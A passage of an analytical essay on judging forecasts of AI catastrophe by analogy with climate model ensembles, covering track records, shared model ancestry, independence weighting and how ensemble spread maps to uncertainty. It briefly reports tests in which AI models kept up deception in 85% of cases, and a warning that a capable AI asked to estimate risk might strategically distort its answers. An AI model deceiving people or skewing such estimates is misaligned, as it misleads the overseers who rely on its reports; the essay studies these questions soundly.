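The expected change is small partly for logical reasons. If someone's probabilities are consistent, their possible future estimates, weighted by how likely they think each one is, must average to their present estimate. Yael's two possible future estimates average 22.9% in this way, which is Yael's present estimate. For the same reason, a sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. A positive finding would still raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, so the 5% figure doesn't mean that a surprise would have little effect.

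Someone outside both groups could use the same question to decide which group to trust. Suppose an outsider gives the two groups equal weight, for a starting estimate of about 12.6%. The concerned group gave a 25% chance that testers would find the abilities, and the sceptics gave 1%. If testers find them, then by Bayes' theorem the concerned group's weight rises to 96% and the outsider's estimate rises to 24%. If testers find nothing by the deadline, the concerned group's weight falls to 43% and the estimate to about 10%.

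The outsider's estimate moves much more in percentage points than the participants' own estimates would, because the calculation treats success on this question as evidence of good judgement about catastrophe in general. The tournament's results did not support that assumption, although this question is more closely related to loss of control than a mathematics test score is.

### Success at mathematics and forecasting

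The mathematics question is whether, by 2030, an AI system will be responsible for solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list, or the Collatz conjecture. It resolves yes only if a panel of experts finds that people identified the key pieces of the solution by prompting the AI. The sceptics, though less worried about AI, gave such a solution twice the probability that the concerned group did.

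By the participants' own estimates, the result should barely affect their views on risk. The concerned group's median estimate was slightly *lower* if an AI solved the problem than if it failed, and the sceptics' estimate was nearly the same either way. Even an AI solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics would therefore be almost useless for choosing between the two groups' views of catastrophe.

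The forecasting question asks whether an AI system will be more accurate than the median forecast of ten superforecasters on 100 questions in 2030. Half of the questions come with a long run of past data, such as the price of oil, and half do not, such as the winner of a close local election. If the AI system is more accurate, the concerned group, which gave that outcome a 33% chance, will have made a better forecast than the sceptics, who gave it 19%. If the answer to both questions is yes, the two AI successes would almost cancel out as evidence about which group to trust, and an outsider who began with equal weights should give the sceptics 54% and the concerned group 46%.

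In 2030, further results from the adversarial collaboration and the tournament will show whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead view long-term risk differently from those who forecast badly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* leaves open how much either side's success by 2030 should raise trust in that side's estimate for 2100.

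### Scoring parts of a model

A risk model can be wrong at one step and right at another, so it may make more sense to score the steps than the people. Murray and colleagues give this as an advantage of putting numbers into a model. If a model predicts that AI will multiply the damage from cyberattacks by ten, and the yearly figures show no increase, its builders know to review it. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

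Cyberattacks are the most promising case for scoring risk models because there are so many of them. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) distinguishes randomness, such as which side of a die will land face up, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is printed on the sides. Intrusions into computer systems are common enough for statistics to describe much of the randomness, whereas most of the uncertainty about existential risk from AI comes from ignorance.

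Even the cyber data are poor. Jackson and colleagues report that damage estimates differ widely between sources. Databases often record an attack but not whether the attackers used AI. It is also becoming harder to tell what would have happened without AI, because more and more attackers use it in ways that outsiders can't see.

They therefore suggest validating parts of a model with experiments. In an *uplift study*, researchers give some novices access to an AI system and others none, then compare how well the two groups do at a task such as a hacking challenge. If a model assumes that AI raises the success rate of one step in an attack from 5% to 15%, a trial with 200 people in each group should produce about 10 successes without AI and 30 with it. If it produces 10 and 12, the 15% figure is probably too high.

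Such a trial would test only one number, not how many groups want to carry out the attack, how defenders would respond or how much damage would follow. It might also miss connections between steps. Jackson and colleagues note that an AI system which is good at writing malicious software is probably good at evading detection too, so a model that treats these steps as independent could be wrong even if every individual number were right. A model could also predict total damage correctly from wrong numbers if it overestimated how many attackers there were and underestimated their success, as with the climate models whose cloud errors cancelled other errors.

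Researchers can measure some early steps toward loss of control. Lohn cites evidence that AI models kept up a deception in 85% of cases in one set of tests. A modeller could compare that figure with an assumed rate of deception. But the tests don't show when a system would start deceiving people in ordinary use, or how society would react.

Optimists and pessimists about existential risk may disagree mostly over forecasts and over what causes what. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found this pattern after using language models to extract the arguments that guests made about AI on a popular podcast. On existential risk, the two camps rarely disagreed about present facts. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agreed on the current state of the technology but not on how fast it would advance or whether people could recover from a failure. Time will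 show how fast it advances, but a record of recovering from small failures is weaker evidence about whether people could recover from a very large one.

When there are no outcomes to compare a model with, modellers can still test whether it is stable. They can vary each input and see how much the result changes, or check whether the same inputs remain the most important when different experts supply the numbers. Jackson and colleagues recommend both checks. A stable model may still leave out the most dangerous path, though, and they acknowledge that the checks don't show whether a model represents the real world accurately.

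### How much a capability forecast should count

Carlsmith's six premises show why a good record of predicting AI capabilities may be little help in estimating the chance of losing control. He gave a probability of 65% to the first premise, that it becomes possible and affordable to build the dangerous kind of system by 2070. If that premise turned out to be true, his estimate that all six hold would rise only from 5.1% to 7.9%. Somebody who also gave the first premise 65% but thought the other five together a hundred times less likely would raise their estimate by the same proportion, so the two estimates would still differ by a factor of 100.

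The sceptical and concerned forecasters were in much the same position. They gave almost identical chances, 90% and 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, so no outcome on that question could show which group forecast better. They disagreed about whether such systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

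Still, ignoring failed forecasts would waste evidence. Several sceptics argued that 2100 is too early for AI to become dangerous enough to cause extinction. The median sceptic gave 2450 as the year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median concerned participant gave 2045. Someone whose low risk estimate depends on slow progress has a reason to revise it if progress has repeatedly been faster than they predicted. So does a concerned forecaster who expects dangerous abilities by 2030, if those abilities haven't appeared by then.

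Track records also affect how much weight to give other people's doubts. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader argued that a long argument's failure to persuade people chosen for their predictive record is a very strong sign that the argument is not good enough. This is reasonable, because long arguments often go wrong. But the superforecasters earned their record mostly on other subjects, and they have done worse than the experts on AI progress, so their doubts deserve weight, but less than their general record would justify.

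A failed forecast bears on some premises and not others, so the fairest response is to correct the premise and recalculate. Suppose a sceptic reaches an estimate of 0.1% by assuming that very powerful AI arrives in 2080 and then brings the same small risk every year until 2100. If it arrives in 2035, there are 65 years of risk instead of 20, and the estimate rises to about 0.3%. The forecasting error therefore explains only a small part of the difference between 0.1% and 25%.

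## Models that share ancestry and errors

Scoring models individually, whether by track record or fit to observations, doesn't show whether they duplicate one another. The Norwegian climate model NorESM1-M, for example, combined the atmosphere and land components of the American model CCSM4 with a different ocean, according to Sanderson and colleagues' list of components. Australia's ACCESS1-0 used a British atmosphere component. A mistake in the American atmosphere component would probably affect the Norwegian results too, so agreement between those two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated ones.

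### How climate models become related

Programmers can often replace one component of a climate model without rewriting the others, so centres borrow components freely. Centres also *fork* models, which means they copy an existing program and develop the copy under a new name. Outsiders may then mistake the copy for a new model.

Besides code, modelling centres share literature, ideas about how to represent a process, and datasets for checking the results, according to *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019). Scientists who change jobs take their methods with them. Two centres that adjust their models to fit the same observations will also get similar results for the present climate, even if their models have very different climate sensitivities.

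Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, drew a family tree of 167 models from published papers and online records. Of these models, 114 took part in CMIP3, CMIP5 or CMIP6. They mainly traced the atmosphere code, because differences in simulated clouds explain most of the disagreement about climate sensitivity. The models came from 38 institutes or groups of institutes in 15 countries, but belonged to only 14 families. That number depends partly on how one divides the tree. Kuma and colleagues separated the two largest families although both descend from one early model, and Kuma (2023), in *Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity*, counts 12 main families.

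The three largest families of models supplied about 50% of the model runs in CMIP3, 52% in CMIP5 and 70% in CMIP6. A run here means a version or resolution of a model, not a repeat from a different starting state. The largest family descends from CCM, an American model, and grew from 3 runs in CMIP3 to 17 in CMIP5 and 32 in CMIP6, according to the *Supplement for ‘Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity’* (2022).

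A model family's size depends partly on how easy its code is to get, so size isn't a sign of quality. The CCM family's code is public, and many European centres hold licences for the code behind the second-largest family. The Canadian model's code is private, and hardly anyone else uses it.

### How much ancestry affects the results

In 2011 Masson and Knutti grouped climate models by how similar their simulated temperature and rainfall were, without using any information about the code. Abramowitz and colleagues report that the groups closely matched which models shared components. In 2018 Boé counted the components that pairs of models had in common and found that sharing even one identical component made two models' results measurably more similar. It made little difference whether that component was the atmosphere, ocean, land or sea ice.

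But models in the same family do not always behave alike. In CMIP6, climate sensitivity varied widely within the large CCM family, although it was above average in all six models of the British HadAM family and below average in all five of the UCLA family.

Pennell and Reichler estimated in 2011 that 24 CMIP3 models were worth only about eight independent ones, judging by how similar their errors were. This is the *effective number of models*. A simple formula shows how quickly it can fall. If n models are equally accurate and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

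n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. With 24 models, a correlation of just 0.087 is enough to bring the effective number down to eight. With 100 models and the same correlation it is 10.4, and it can never exceed 1/ρ, or 11.5. Adding more models of the same kind soon achieves almost nothing.

Ancestry can also distort comparisons between generations of models. Average climate sensitivity rose by 0.47 °C from CMIP5 to CMIP6. Kuma and colleagues recalculated both averages using weights based on the models' family tree. They gave each founding ancestor an equal share of the weight and divided it among its descendants, branch by branch. The rise shrank to 0.06 °C, which suggests that much of the original increase occurred because high-sensitivity families contributed more runs to CMIP6.

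This is weaker evidence than it looks. The energy that doubled carbon dioxide traps and the energy lost per degree of warming together determine climate sensitivity. The family-tree weights increased the difference between generations in both quantities, and the two differences then largely cancelled. The two generations also need not agree, since the newer models include real improvements.

Weighting by family can also conflict badly with weighting by performance. Kuma and colleagues compare the sensitivities of 53 CMIP6 models from ten families. CanESM5, one of the hot models, is the only model in its family. It gets about 2% of the weight if all models count equally, but 10% if all families do. Brunner and colleagues had given it almost no weight based on its performance. A family tree doesn't show whether a model is unusual because it adds information or because it is wrong.

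### The independence half of the formula

The weighting formula that Knutti, Sanderson and Brunner used therefore has two halves. It multiplies the performance weight by an *independence weight*, which is

1 / (1 + Σ exp(−S²/σ²))

Here S is the distance between the model and one other model, and the sum runs over all the other models. Climate scientists measure S much as they measure a model's distance from observations, but with the other model's results in place of the observations. The constant σ, which has its own value in this half of the formula, sets how close two models must be to count as near-copies.

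If two models are identical, S is 0, so exp(−S²/σ²) is 1. If no other model is close to them, each gets a weight of 1/(1 + 1), or a half, and together they count as one model. Three identical models get a third each. If the two versions of CanESM5 get a weight of a half each, they no longer raise the mean sensitivity of the three-model ensemble.

The penalty shrinks as the distance between two models grows. Two models half σ apart each get a weight of 0.56, which rises to 0.73 at σ and 0.98 at twice σ. Only exact copies lose weight if σ is very small, but if it is very large, every model counts as a copy of every other and they all get the same low weight, which amounts to equal weighting again.

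Sanderson and colleagues used what they already knew about ancestry to look for a σ that would give each of n known variants a weight of about 1/n, while models with no obvious relatives kept nearly all their weight. The best value was 0.48 times the distance between the best model and the observations. The table shows some of the resulting weights, before the final step that makes them sum to one.

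| Model | Independence weight | Performance weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI-ESM-P (Germany), one of three variants | 0.36 | 1.54 | 0.56 |
| GISS-E2-R p1 (United States), one of four variants | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| MIROC-ESM (Japan), one of two variants | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| CCSM4 (United States) | 0.43 | 1.57 | 0.68 |
| NorESM1-M (Norway) | 0.83 | 1.06 | 0.88 |
| INM-CM4 (Russia), no obvious relatives | 0.95 | 1.13 | 1.08 |

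The Russian model gets almost twice the weight of the German one, although it fits the observations less well. The three German variants together still outweigh the Russian model. Across the ensemble, the independence weights partly cancelled the performance weights, which is one reason weighting changed the projections only moderately.

NorESM1-M keeps 83% of its weight even though it shares its atmosphere and land components with CCSM4. Its different ocean may have made it a different model, or a distance based on results may miss errors that the shared code will cause in a warmer climate.

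The independence weights of all 41 models in the study add up to about 28, a proportionally much smaller reduction than Pennell and Reichler's 24 to eight. The two calculations measure different things. With this σ, the formula penalises only near-copies, whereas errors can be correlated across models with quite different overall results. Gavin (2018) points out in *Model Independence Day* that two models with separate code and histories can still contain the same false assumption. Independence weighting cannot correct an error that every model shares, because it only moves weight from one model to another.

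### What happens when copies are added

Grusdt and colleagues tested whether weighting can handle copies of a model without explicitly accounting for independence. They built two artificial models of the world's temperatures. Model 1 was perfect in the Eastern Hemisphere and had random errors in the Western, and Model 2 was the other way round. Because the two were equally accurate, each should ideally get half the weight. They then added as many as ten copies of Model 2 and calculated the weights in two ways.

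One way to weight the models is to score each one separately on how well it fits the observations. Every copy of Model 2 fits as well as Model 1 does, so each copy gets the same weight as Model 1. With ten copies of Model 2, Model 1's share falls from 1/2 to 1/11, and Model 2's total rises to 10/11.

The other way is to choose the weights that make the ensemble's *average* fit the observations best. Adding copies of Model 2 doesn't change which averages are possible, because only the total weight on Model 2 and its copies matters. Model 1 therefore kept half the weight no matter how many copies were added. Results were similar when both models had random errors everywhere, and when Grusdt and colleagues used two real models, one German and one American.

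They conclude that fitting the whole ensemble makes separate independence weights unnecessary, but this is true only if there are enough data. As in their work on climate sensitivity, they had to start from a prior, a judgement about the weights made before seeing the data. The prior treated all 11 entries alike, which gave Model 2 an expected share of 10/11. That share would have stayed the same without observations, but a global map of temperatures was informative enough to bring it down to a half.

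Fitting the ensemble also tends to make the projections look too certain, because averages of models vary less than the models do. Grusdt and colleagues projected warming with 38 CMIP6 models, first using weights drawn from the prior alone. The range of the unweighted models was on average 1.36 times as wide as the range these weights produced, so the weighting had removed about a quarter of the range before they used any evidence. When they used a prior that favoured nearly equal weights, the range was extremely narrow and the evidence hardly changed it. They recommend publishing the projections from the prior weights beside the final ones, so that readers can see how much of the narrowing comes from data.

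### Models that agree because they are right

The main objection to independence weights is that two models close to the truth must also be close to each other, so penalising similarity would favour models that are wrong in unusual ways. A modelling centre may also copy a component because it is the best available. Kuma and colleagues warn that weighting for diversity can give outliers too much influence and widen the range artificially.

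For the models Sanderson and colleagues weighted, the danger is small. If two models were each as close to the observations as the best one and their errors were unrelated, they would be √2 times that distance apart, or about 2.9σ, and the penalty would be negligible. But if their errors shrank to a quarter of their size, the models would be only 0.74σ apart and each model's weight would fall to 0.63. The danger therefore grows as models improve, unless climate scientists reduce σ.

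Abramowitz and colleagues accept that models should be alike in some ways, since they all describe the same climate. They suggest counting only similarities that observations do not explain. Two models that use the same doubtful formula for clouds are duplicates in that respect, but using the same well-established equations for the motion of air does not make them duplicates in any worrying sense.

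Another approach is to compare the models' errors instead of their results. Two accurate models may have nearly identical results, but if they are independent, their small remaining errors should be unrelated. Natural variability complicates this because it makes the errors of even perfect, independent models correlate. Suppose two such models and the real Earth each have their own random warm and cold years, all with variance v. Subtracting the Earth's record from each model leaves two errors with variance 2v, and because both contain the Earth's random years, their covariance is v. The correlation is then v/2v, or 0.5.

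As a general rule, Abramowitz and colleagues recommend using one model per institution, removing near-copies from other institutions, and keeping additional models from the same institution if they are clearly different. In CMIP5, this rule gave similar results to more elaborate methods. They concede that the rule may stop working as institutions copy more from each other, and Kuma and colleagues' results give some reason for concern. Across six processes that amplify or dampen warming, Kuma and colleagues' family-tree weights reduced the typical difference between CMIP5 and CMIP6 by about 45%, while giving each institute equal weight increased it by more than a third.

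Ignoring dependence is also risky. Abramowitz and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Herger and others in which choosing models by performance alone could give a worse average than choosing them at random. This was likely because the top performers included closely related models with the same errors. Abramowitz and colleagues advise testing any correction for dependence on data that wasn't used to set it, and they admit that it is unclear what to do once models begin to converge on the true climate.

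### Family ties among AI risk models

Some of the borrowing between AI risk models is well documented. Cotra's 2020 timeline report relied partly on comparisons with the human brain and evolution, a method known as *biological anchors*. In 2023 her Open Philanthropy colleague Tom Davidson extended her framework into a model of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human work to doing nearly all of it. If training powerful AI takes much less computation than Cotra assumed, both models predict its arrival too late.

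Carlsmith also wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, and he says in it that his views on when dangerous AI will become possible come partly from the organisation's own investigations, including Cotra's. Open Philanthropy staff also recommended some of the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration. These links don't make the estimates wrong, but a reader shouldn't treat the high risk estimates in Carlsmith's report and among those participants as independent findings.

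Models can also be related through their data. Jackson and colleagues describe a set of cyberattack models by Barrett and others that estimates how much AI helps attackers, mainly from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. If the best AI systems reach the top of a benchmark, their scores stop rising even if their abilities keep improving. Every model that uses the benchmark could then underestimate the danger at once. Timeline models that extend the same trends in computing prices and spending have a similar weakness, as do some of the models that Epoch AI weighted against each other.

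AI risk modellers may soon make their models much more dependent on one another. Jackson and colleagues propose that groups build their models from standard parts, such as common descriptions of the steps in an attack. This would save work and make results easier to compare. MITRE ATT&CK, an existing catalogue of attackers' methods, is a starting point for cyberattacks, but loss of control has no equivalent. The proposal is in tension with their advice to run several models with different assumptions, because people learn less from comparing models that share more parts. Climate modellers made the same trade-off when they borrowed components. AI risk modellers could lessen the problem by standardising definitions and data formats while leaving each group to make its own estimates of contested quantities.

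Language models that simulate experts are an extreme case of shared ancestry. Both Murray's and Barrett's groups have tried them, because few human experts understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity. The answers depend heavily on the training text, which may include the reports and surveys that the simulated experts are supposed to supplement. Asking one language model to answer as ten specialists is closer to running one climate model ten times than to consulting ten modelling centres.

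Kauk's 241 language models are not much better as a panel. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), they would be equivalent to about two independent forecasters under the formula for the effective number.

Jackson and colleagues also warn of *epistemic circularity*, because the systems that estimate the risk are of the same kind as those that pose it. A more capable system might strategically distort its answers. They don't reject simulated experts, given how few human ones there are, but they want human oversight and much better validation. Some studies have found that simulated and human estimates are highly correlated, but this is reassuring only if the language model had not already learned the human estimates from its training text.

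### Measuring distance without a map of results

Applying the independence formula to AI risk models would require defining S for them. The difference between two models' final probabilities would be a poor measure. Carlsmith's original estimate and the median answer in the survey of AI researchers are both about 5%, so S would be close to zero and the formula would treat them as near-duplicates, although one is a single argument and the other a survey result. Carlsmith's low-end and high-end figures give 1% and 40%, so S would be large even though both are versions of the same argument. Climate scientists largely avoid these problems because they compare thousands of values, and two unrelated models are unlikely to match in all of them.

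Without outcomes to check them against, models of AI catastrophe can't be compared by their errors. Fitting the whole ensemble would leave the weights at their prior values, and if the prior gives every model equal weight, copying a model increases the total weight on its view. That leaves shared ancestry, which could be judged by common premises, inputs or authors.

*Premises* are closest to what matters. One could list the contested premises of each model and divide the number that two models share by the number that appear in either. This fraction is 1 for models with the same premises and 0 for models that share none, so it can replace exp(−S²/σ²) in the formula. Suppose models A and B share four of the eight premises that appear in either, and model C shares none with A or B. A and B each get a weight of 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, and C gets 1. After scaling the weights to add up to 100%,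 A and B have about 29% each and C has about 43%.

By Abramowitz and colleagues' reasoning, the list should leave out premises that the evidence has settled, because agreement on those is no sign of copying. But people will disagree about which premises are settled. Comparing premises word for word could also make related arguments look independent, since Carlsmith's six-premise argument and his shorter restatement might have no sentence in common.

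*Inputs* are easier to check, at least for models with published calculations. If two timeline models use the same estimate of the computation needed, changing that estimate will shift both results but not a base-rate estimate that ignores computing power. A series of such changes would give each model a profile of responses, and S could be the distance between two profiles. This is closer to what climate scientists do when they run many models through a common experiment. It would work poorly for written scenarios, which at best show the direction of a change.

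*Authors and institutions* are the simplest basis for grouping models. With one vote per institution, the reports by Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith would share a single vote. That seems to give too little weight to Davidson's 2021 report, which used base rates rather than biological anchors. The rule also misses borrowing between organisations, since anybody can adopt the premises of a published report.

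How related models are counted matters most when their estimates are far from the rest. Suppose three related models each give a 10% chance of catastrophe and an unrelated one gives 0.1%. The unweighted average of all four is 7.5%. If the three related models count as one, the average falls to about 5%. If they share only half their contested premises with each other and are weighted accordingly, it is about 6%.

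## What the spread of an ensemble does and does not measure

After climate scientists remove or discount the near-copies in an ensemble, the remaining models still disagree. The spread of their results, which many people treat as the uncertainty about the real climate, measures that uncertainty only if the models relate to the truth in a particular way. Statisticians have two main accounts of that relationship, which lead to very different conclusions from the same results.

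### Two readings of the same results

On the *truth-centred* reading, each model's result is the truth plus an error of its own. An IPCC expert meeting in 2010 described each model as "sampled from a distribution centered around the truth", a definition quoted by Annan and Hargreaves (2011), in *Understanding and Interpreting Climate Model Ensembles*. The models are then like repeated measurements with an imperfect thermometer. If their errors are independent and the results have a standard deviation of s, the average of n models has a typical error of

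s / √n

On the *statistically indistinguishable* reading, the truth behaves like one more model from the same population. It may lie anywhere in the range where a model might lie, and its typical distance from the models' average is

s × √(1 + 1/n)

The 1 under the square root represents the truth's distance from the centre of the population, and the 1/n represents uncertainty about where that centre is. Adding models reduces only the 1/n term.

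Suppose the models' climate sensitivities average 3 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C. If the results follow a bell curve, the truth should fall in these ranges with 90% probability:

| Reading | 5 models | 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-centred | 2.3 to 3.7 °C | 2.8 to 3.2 °C |
| Statistically indistinguishable | 1.2 to 4.8 °C | 1.3 to 4.7 °C |

Having ten times as many models narrows the first range by about two thirds and the second by only 8%.

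In *Reliability of IPCC AR4 CMIP3 ensemble*, a blog post about one of their papers, Annan and Hargreaves (2010) applied both readings to the CMIP3 models. For the truth-centred reading, they argued that if each of 20 models has an independent 50% chance of being above the truth, between 6 and 14 of them should be below it about 96% of the time. When the models' values are ranked by size, the truth should therefore lie between the sixth and the fifteenth, however extreme the others are. With 200 models, the same reasoning would confine the truth to roughly the middle eighth of the ranking.

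This kind of argument gave a 90% range for climate sensitivity of 2.7 to 3.4 °C, which Annan and Hargreaves considered absurd. The argument also implies that scientists could predict the climate almost perfectly by building enough models, without new theory or observations. The indistinguishable reading gave 2.1 to 4.4 °C. They thought this reasonable but partly lucky, because with so few models, the most extreme ones determine the ends of the range. The IPCC's very likely range in 2021, which did not use the models' sensitivities as evidence, was 2 to 5 °C, much closer to the second result.

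### Which reading fits the observations

On the truth-centred reading, the average should also approach the observations as more models are added. But when Knutti, Furrer and colleagues averaged more and more CMIP3 models, more than half of the error remained.

This may not be a defect in the ensemble, because the indistinguishable reading predicts something similar. If a model and the truth are both random draws from a population with standard deviation s, they are typically √2 × s apart, while the average of infinitely many models is typically s from the truth. Averaging therefore removes only 29% of the error, even if no model has copied another.

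The standard test of the indistinguishable reading in weather forecasting is the *rank histogram*. For each place on the map, forecasters sort the models' values and note where the observed value falls among them. With nine models there are ten possible positions, so if the observation is like another model, each position should occur about 10% of the time and the histogram will be flat. If the ensemble is too narrow, the observation will fall outside the models' range too often, and the histogram will be high at both ends. If the ensemble is too broad, the histogram will have a hump in the middle.

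Annan and Hargreaves ran this test on surface temperature, rainfall and air pressure. The histograms had a slight hump, a small but statistically significant departure from flat, which suggests that the spread was, if anything, too large. Annan and Hargreaves concluded that the common worry that climate ensembles are too narrow came from reading them as truth-centred. They thought the result made equal weighting a reasonable starting point, though it left room for weighting by skill.

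The test has limited power. A map has thousands of grid cells, but neighbouring cells are so similar that a CMIP3 map of one of these quantities is equivalent to only about 4 to 11 independent observations. Modellers had also seen much of the data while building and adjusting their models. Hargreaves (2011) points out that a good fit to the modern climate does not establish that the ensemble is reliable for projections. The last ice age is a more demanding test because its climate was so different from today's. Two multi-model ensembles passed simple tests against reconstructed sea temperatures from that period.

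### Spread as a lower bound

Stainforth, Allen and colleagues (2007), in *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions*, are much less willing to infer probabilities from an ensemble. They describe its range as "a lower bound on the maximum range of uncertainty", meaning that the real possibilities extend at least as far as the models' results, and probably further.

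Stainforth and colleagues' main example is an ensemble of 408 versions of one British model with different parameters. When carbon dioxide was doubled, the simulated change in winter rainfall over the Mediterranean ranged from a 28% decrease to a 20% increase. They expected more experiments to widen the range, because researchers had tried only some of the plausible settings.

They also distinguish *model uncertainty*, which scientists can explore by trying other parameters and formulas, from *model inadequacy*. A model is inadequate if no available setting would make it behave like the real climate in every way that matters. They compare this to a lifelong resident of Spain visiting South Africa, who may expect different speed limits but not think of cars driving on the left. Considering many possible speed limits would not help. In 2007, for example, most climate models had no carbon cycle,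 and varying their cloud parameters could not reveal what it would do. Many have added one since.

Stainforth and colleagues also object to treating the share of models with some result as its probability, because that share depends on arbitrary choices, such as how a modeller defines a parameter. Suppose ice falls through clouds at a rate between 0.5 and 2, in some unit. If a modeller samples that range evenly, a third of the runs will have a rate below 1. But the modeller could describe the same physics by how long the ice stays in the cloud, which is one divided by the rate and also runs from 0.5 to 2. Sampling the time evenly gives two thirds of the runs a rate below 1, so the results from slow-falling ice become twice as common.

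Stainforth and colleagues call it futile to weight models by their fit to observations. If one model is five standard errors from the observations and another is seven, they would rather conclude that both are unrealistic than trust the first one more. This objection is serious for regional rainfall but weaker for global temperature, where they accept that agreement with much simpler calculations makes the results more robust.

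The spread of an ensemble is a lower bound on uncertainty only until other evidence counts against part of the range, as it did for the hot models in 2021. The spread is therefore a starting estimate, which may need to be narrowed in light of such evidence or widened to account for processes the models leave out.

### Allowing for errors that no model reveals

Statisticians have proposed a third reading to deal with shared errors. In *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations from multiple climate models*, Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle (2019) find neither of the first two satisfactory, because the truth-centred reading becomes more precise with every added model and the indistinguishable reading treats the Earth as another model. In their version, the truth comes from a population with the same centre as the models but a standard deviation κ times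 as large, where κ is at least 1. Setting κ to 1 gives the indistinguishable reading.

Choosing κ is difficult because it represents the ways in which all the models differ from the real climate, and nobody has future observations from which to estimate those differences. Projections can still be useful after the spread is widened. For the Arctic, where past and future temperatures are closely related across the models, Sansom and colleagues used observations to reduce the uncertainty by up to 30% in some places.

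The IPCC has used judgement to make a similar allowance. Its 2013 report took the range that contained the middle 90% of the models' results and called it only *likely* (at least 66%) to contain the real outcome. In the highest-emissions scenario, for example, that range was 2.6 to 4.8 °C of warming by the end of the century, relative to 1986–2005. The IPCC therefore put the chance of an outcome outside the range at up to 34%, rather than 10%.

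If the probability were exactly 66% and the uncertainty followed a bell curve, κ would be about 1.7 and the 90% range would be about 1.8 to 5.6 °C. The IPCC did not publish that wider range, so a reader preparing for an unlikely but severe outcome knows that the models understate its probability but not by how much.

### When agreement among models is evidence

Different climate models sometimes all support the same conclusion, and philosophers disagree about how much this should increase confidence in it. Wendy Parker argued in 2018 that when today's models agree on an interesting hypothesis about future climate, scientists cannot infer that they should be significantly more confident in it. She reasoned that the models share errors, so they might agree because they are all wrong in the same way.

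Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, accepts that agreement is often uninformative but disputes the reason. He argues that models need very little independence for their agreement to count as evidence. To use invented figures, suppose a model has an 80% chance of putting climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5 °C if the true value is in that range, and a 60% chance if it is not. A result in the range is then 1.33 times as probable if the true value is there, so it raises a 50% probability that the true value is in the range to 57%. Ten independent models with such results would raise it to 95%. Ten exact copies would still raise it, but only to 57%.

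The evidence from several models can be written as a product:

combined likelihood ratio = (S₁ / S₂) × product of the models' individual ratios

If the hypothesis is true, the models agree S₁ times as often as independent models would, and if it is false, S₂ times as often. Their agreement still supports the hypothesis as long as S₂/S₁ is smaller than the product of the individual ratios. Dependence cancels the evidence only if it raises the chance of agreement much more when the hypothesis is false than when it is true.

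Each model must also be more likely to support the hypothesis when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Dethier thinks it implausible that a climate model would fail this condition unnoticed, because scientists test the models so thoroughly.

Dethier thinks the problem is that scientists usually want to choose between hypotheses that overlap. If every model puts climate sensitivity between 2.1 and 4.4 °C, then all their estimates fall between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, but also between 2 and 5 °C and between 1 and 6 °C. Their agreement is evidence against values outside those ranges, but it doesn't determine which range to adopt. If he is right, scientists may still learn more from the models in other ways, such as by analyzing their results statistically.

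Dethier's argument is convincing for broad yes-or-no questions, but shared errors can still mislead. Climate models largely agreed on where the ocean would warm fastest, for example, but the ocean warmed in a different pattern. The argument is also harder to apply to AI risk. Carlsmith's original estimate of about 5% and the survey mean of 16.2% both put the risk above 1%, but they also both put it above 0.5% and above 2%. Nobody has tested whether either source is more likely to give a high figure when the risk is high.

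### Varying the numbers inside one structure

The spread also depends on what the modellers varied. Some climate scientists build an ensemble from a single model by changing its parameters, as Stainforth and colleagues did. Three such ensembles gave these approximate ranges for climate sensitivity:

| Model behind the ensemble | Range of climate sensitivity |
|---|---|
| CAM (United States) | 2 to 3 °C |
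| HadSM3 (United Kingdom) | 2 to 5 °C |
| MIROC3.2 (Japan) | 4 to 10 °C |

The American and Japanese ranges do not overlap. Someone with only one of these models could vary its parameters thoroughly and still get a range that excludes most of what the other model's structure allows. How the researchers chose the parameters also affects the ranges. In rank histogram tests, single-model ensembles were generally more likely than multi-model ones to be too narrow, with observations often falling outside their range.

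*Dissolving AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by a health economist, is the closest equivalent for AI. It varied the inputs of a single chain of probabilities, a version of Carlsmith's decomposition. The chain estimates how likely human-level AI, if invented, is to escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe. The economist surveyed 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk. For each of the chain's six steps, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random. It then multiplied the six answers together, and repeated the whole process 5,000 times.

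The risk was below 3% in about half of the runs and 50% or more in about 5% of them. The essay's headline estimate of 1.6% is a geometric mean of the odds. The ordinary average was about 9.6%, so the choice of average made a sixfold difference.

The results bunch near zero because one low probability in a chain lowers the product more than one high probability can raise it. Six steps at 60% multiply to 4.7%. If one step falls to 10%, the product is 0.8%, and raising another step to 100% brings it back only to 1.3%. The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why people see no sign of alien civilisations. They argued that a large expected number of civilisations is compatible with a good chance that there are none.

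The essay was right that a single figure can hide a very uneven distribution. It also helped show where respondents disagreed. Those who considered themselves experts gave about a 75% chance that people would fail to contain a misbehaving AI, while the others gave roughly even odds. The two groups differed much less on the other steps.

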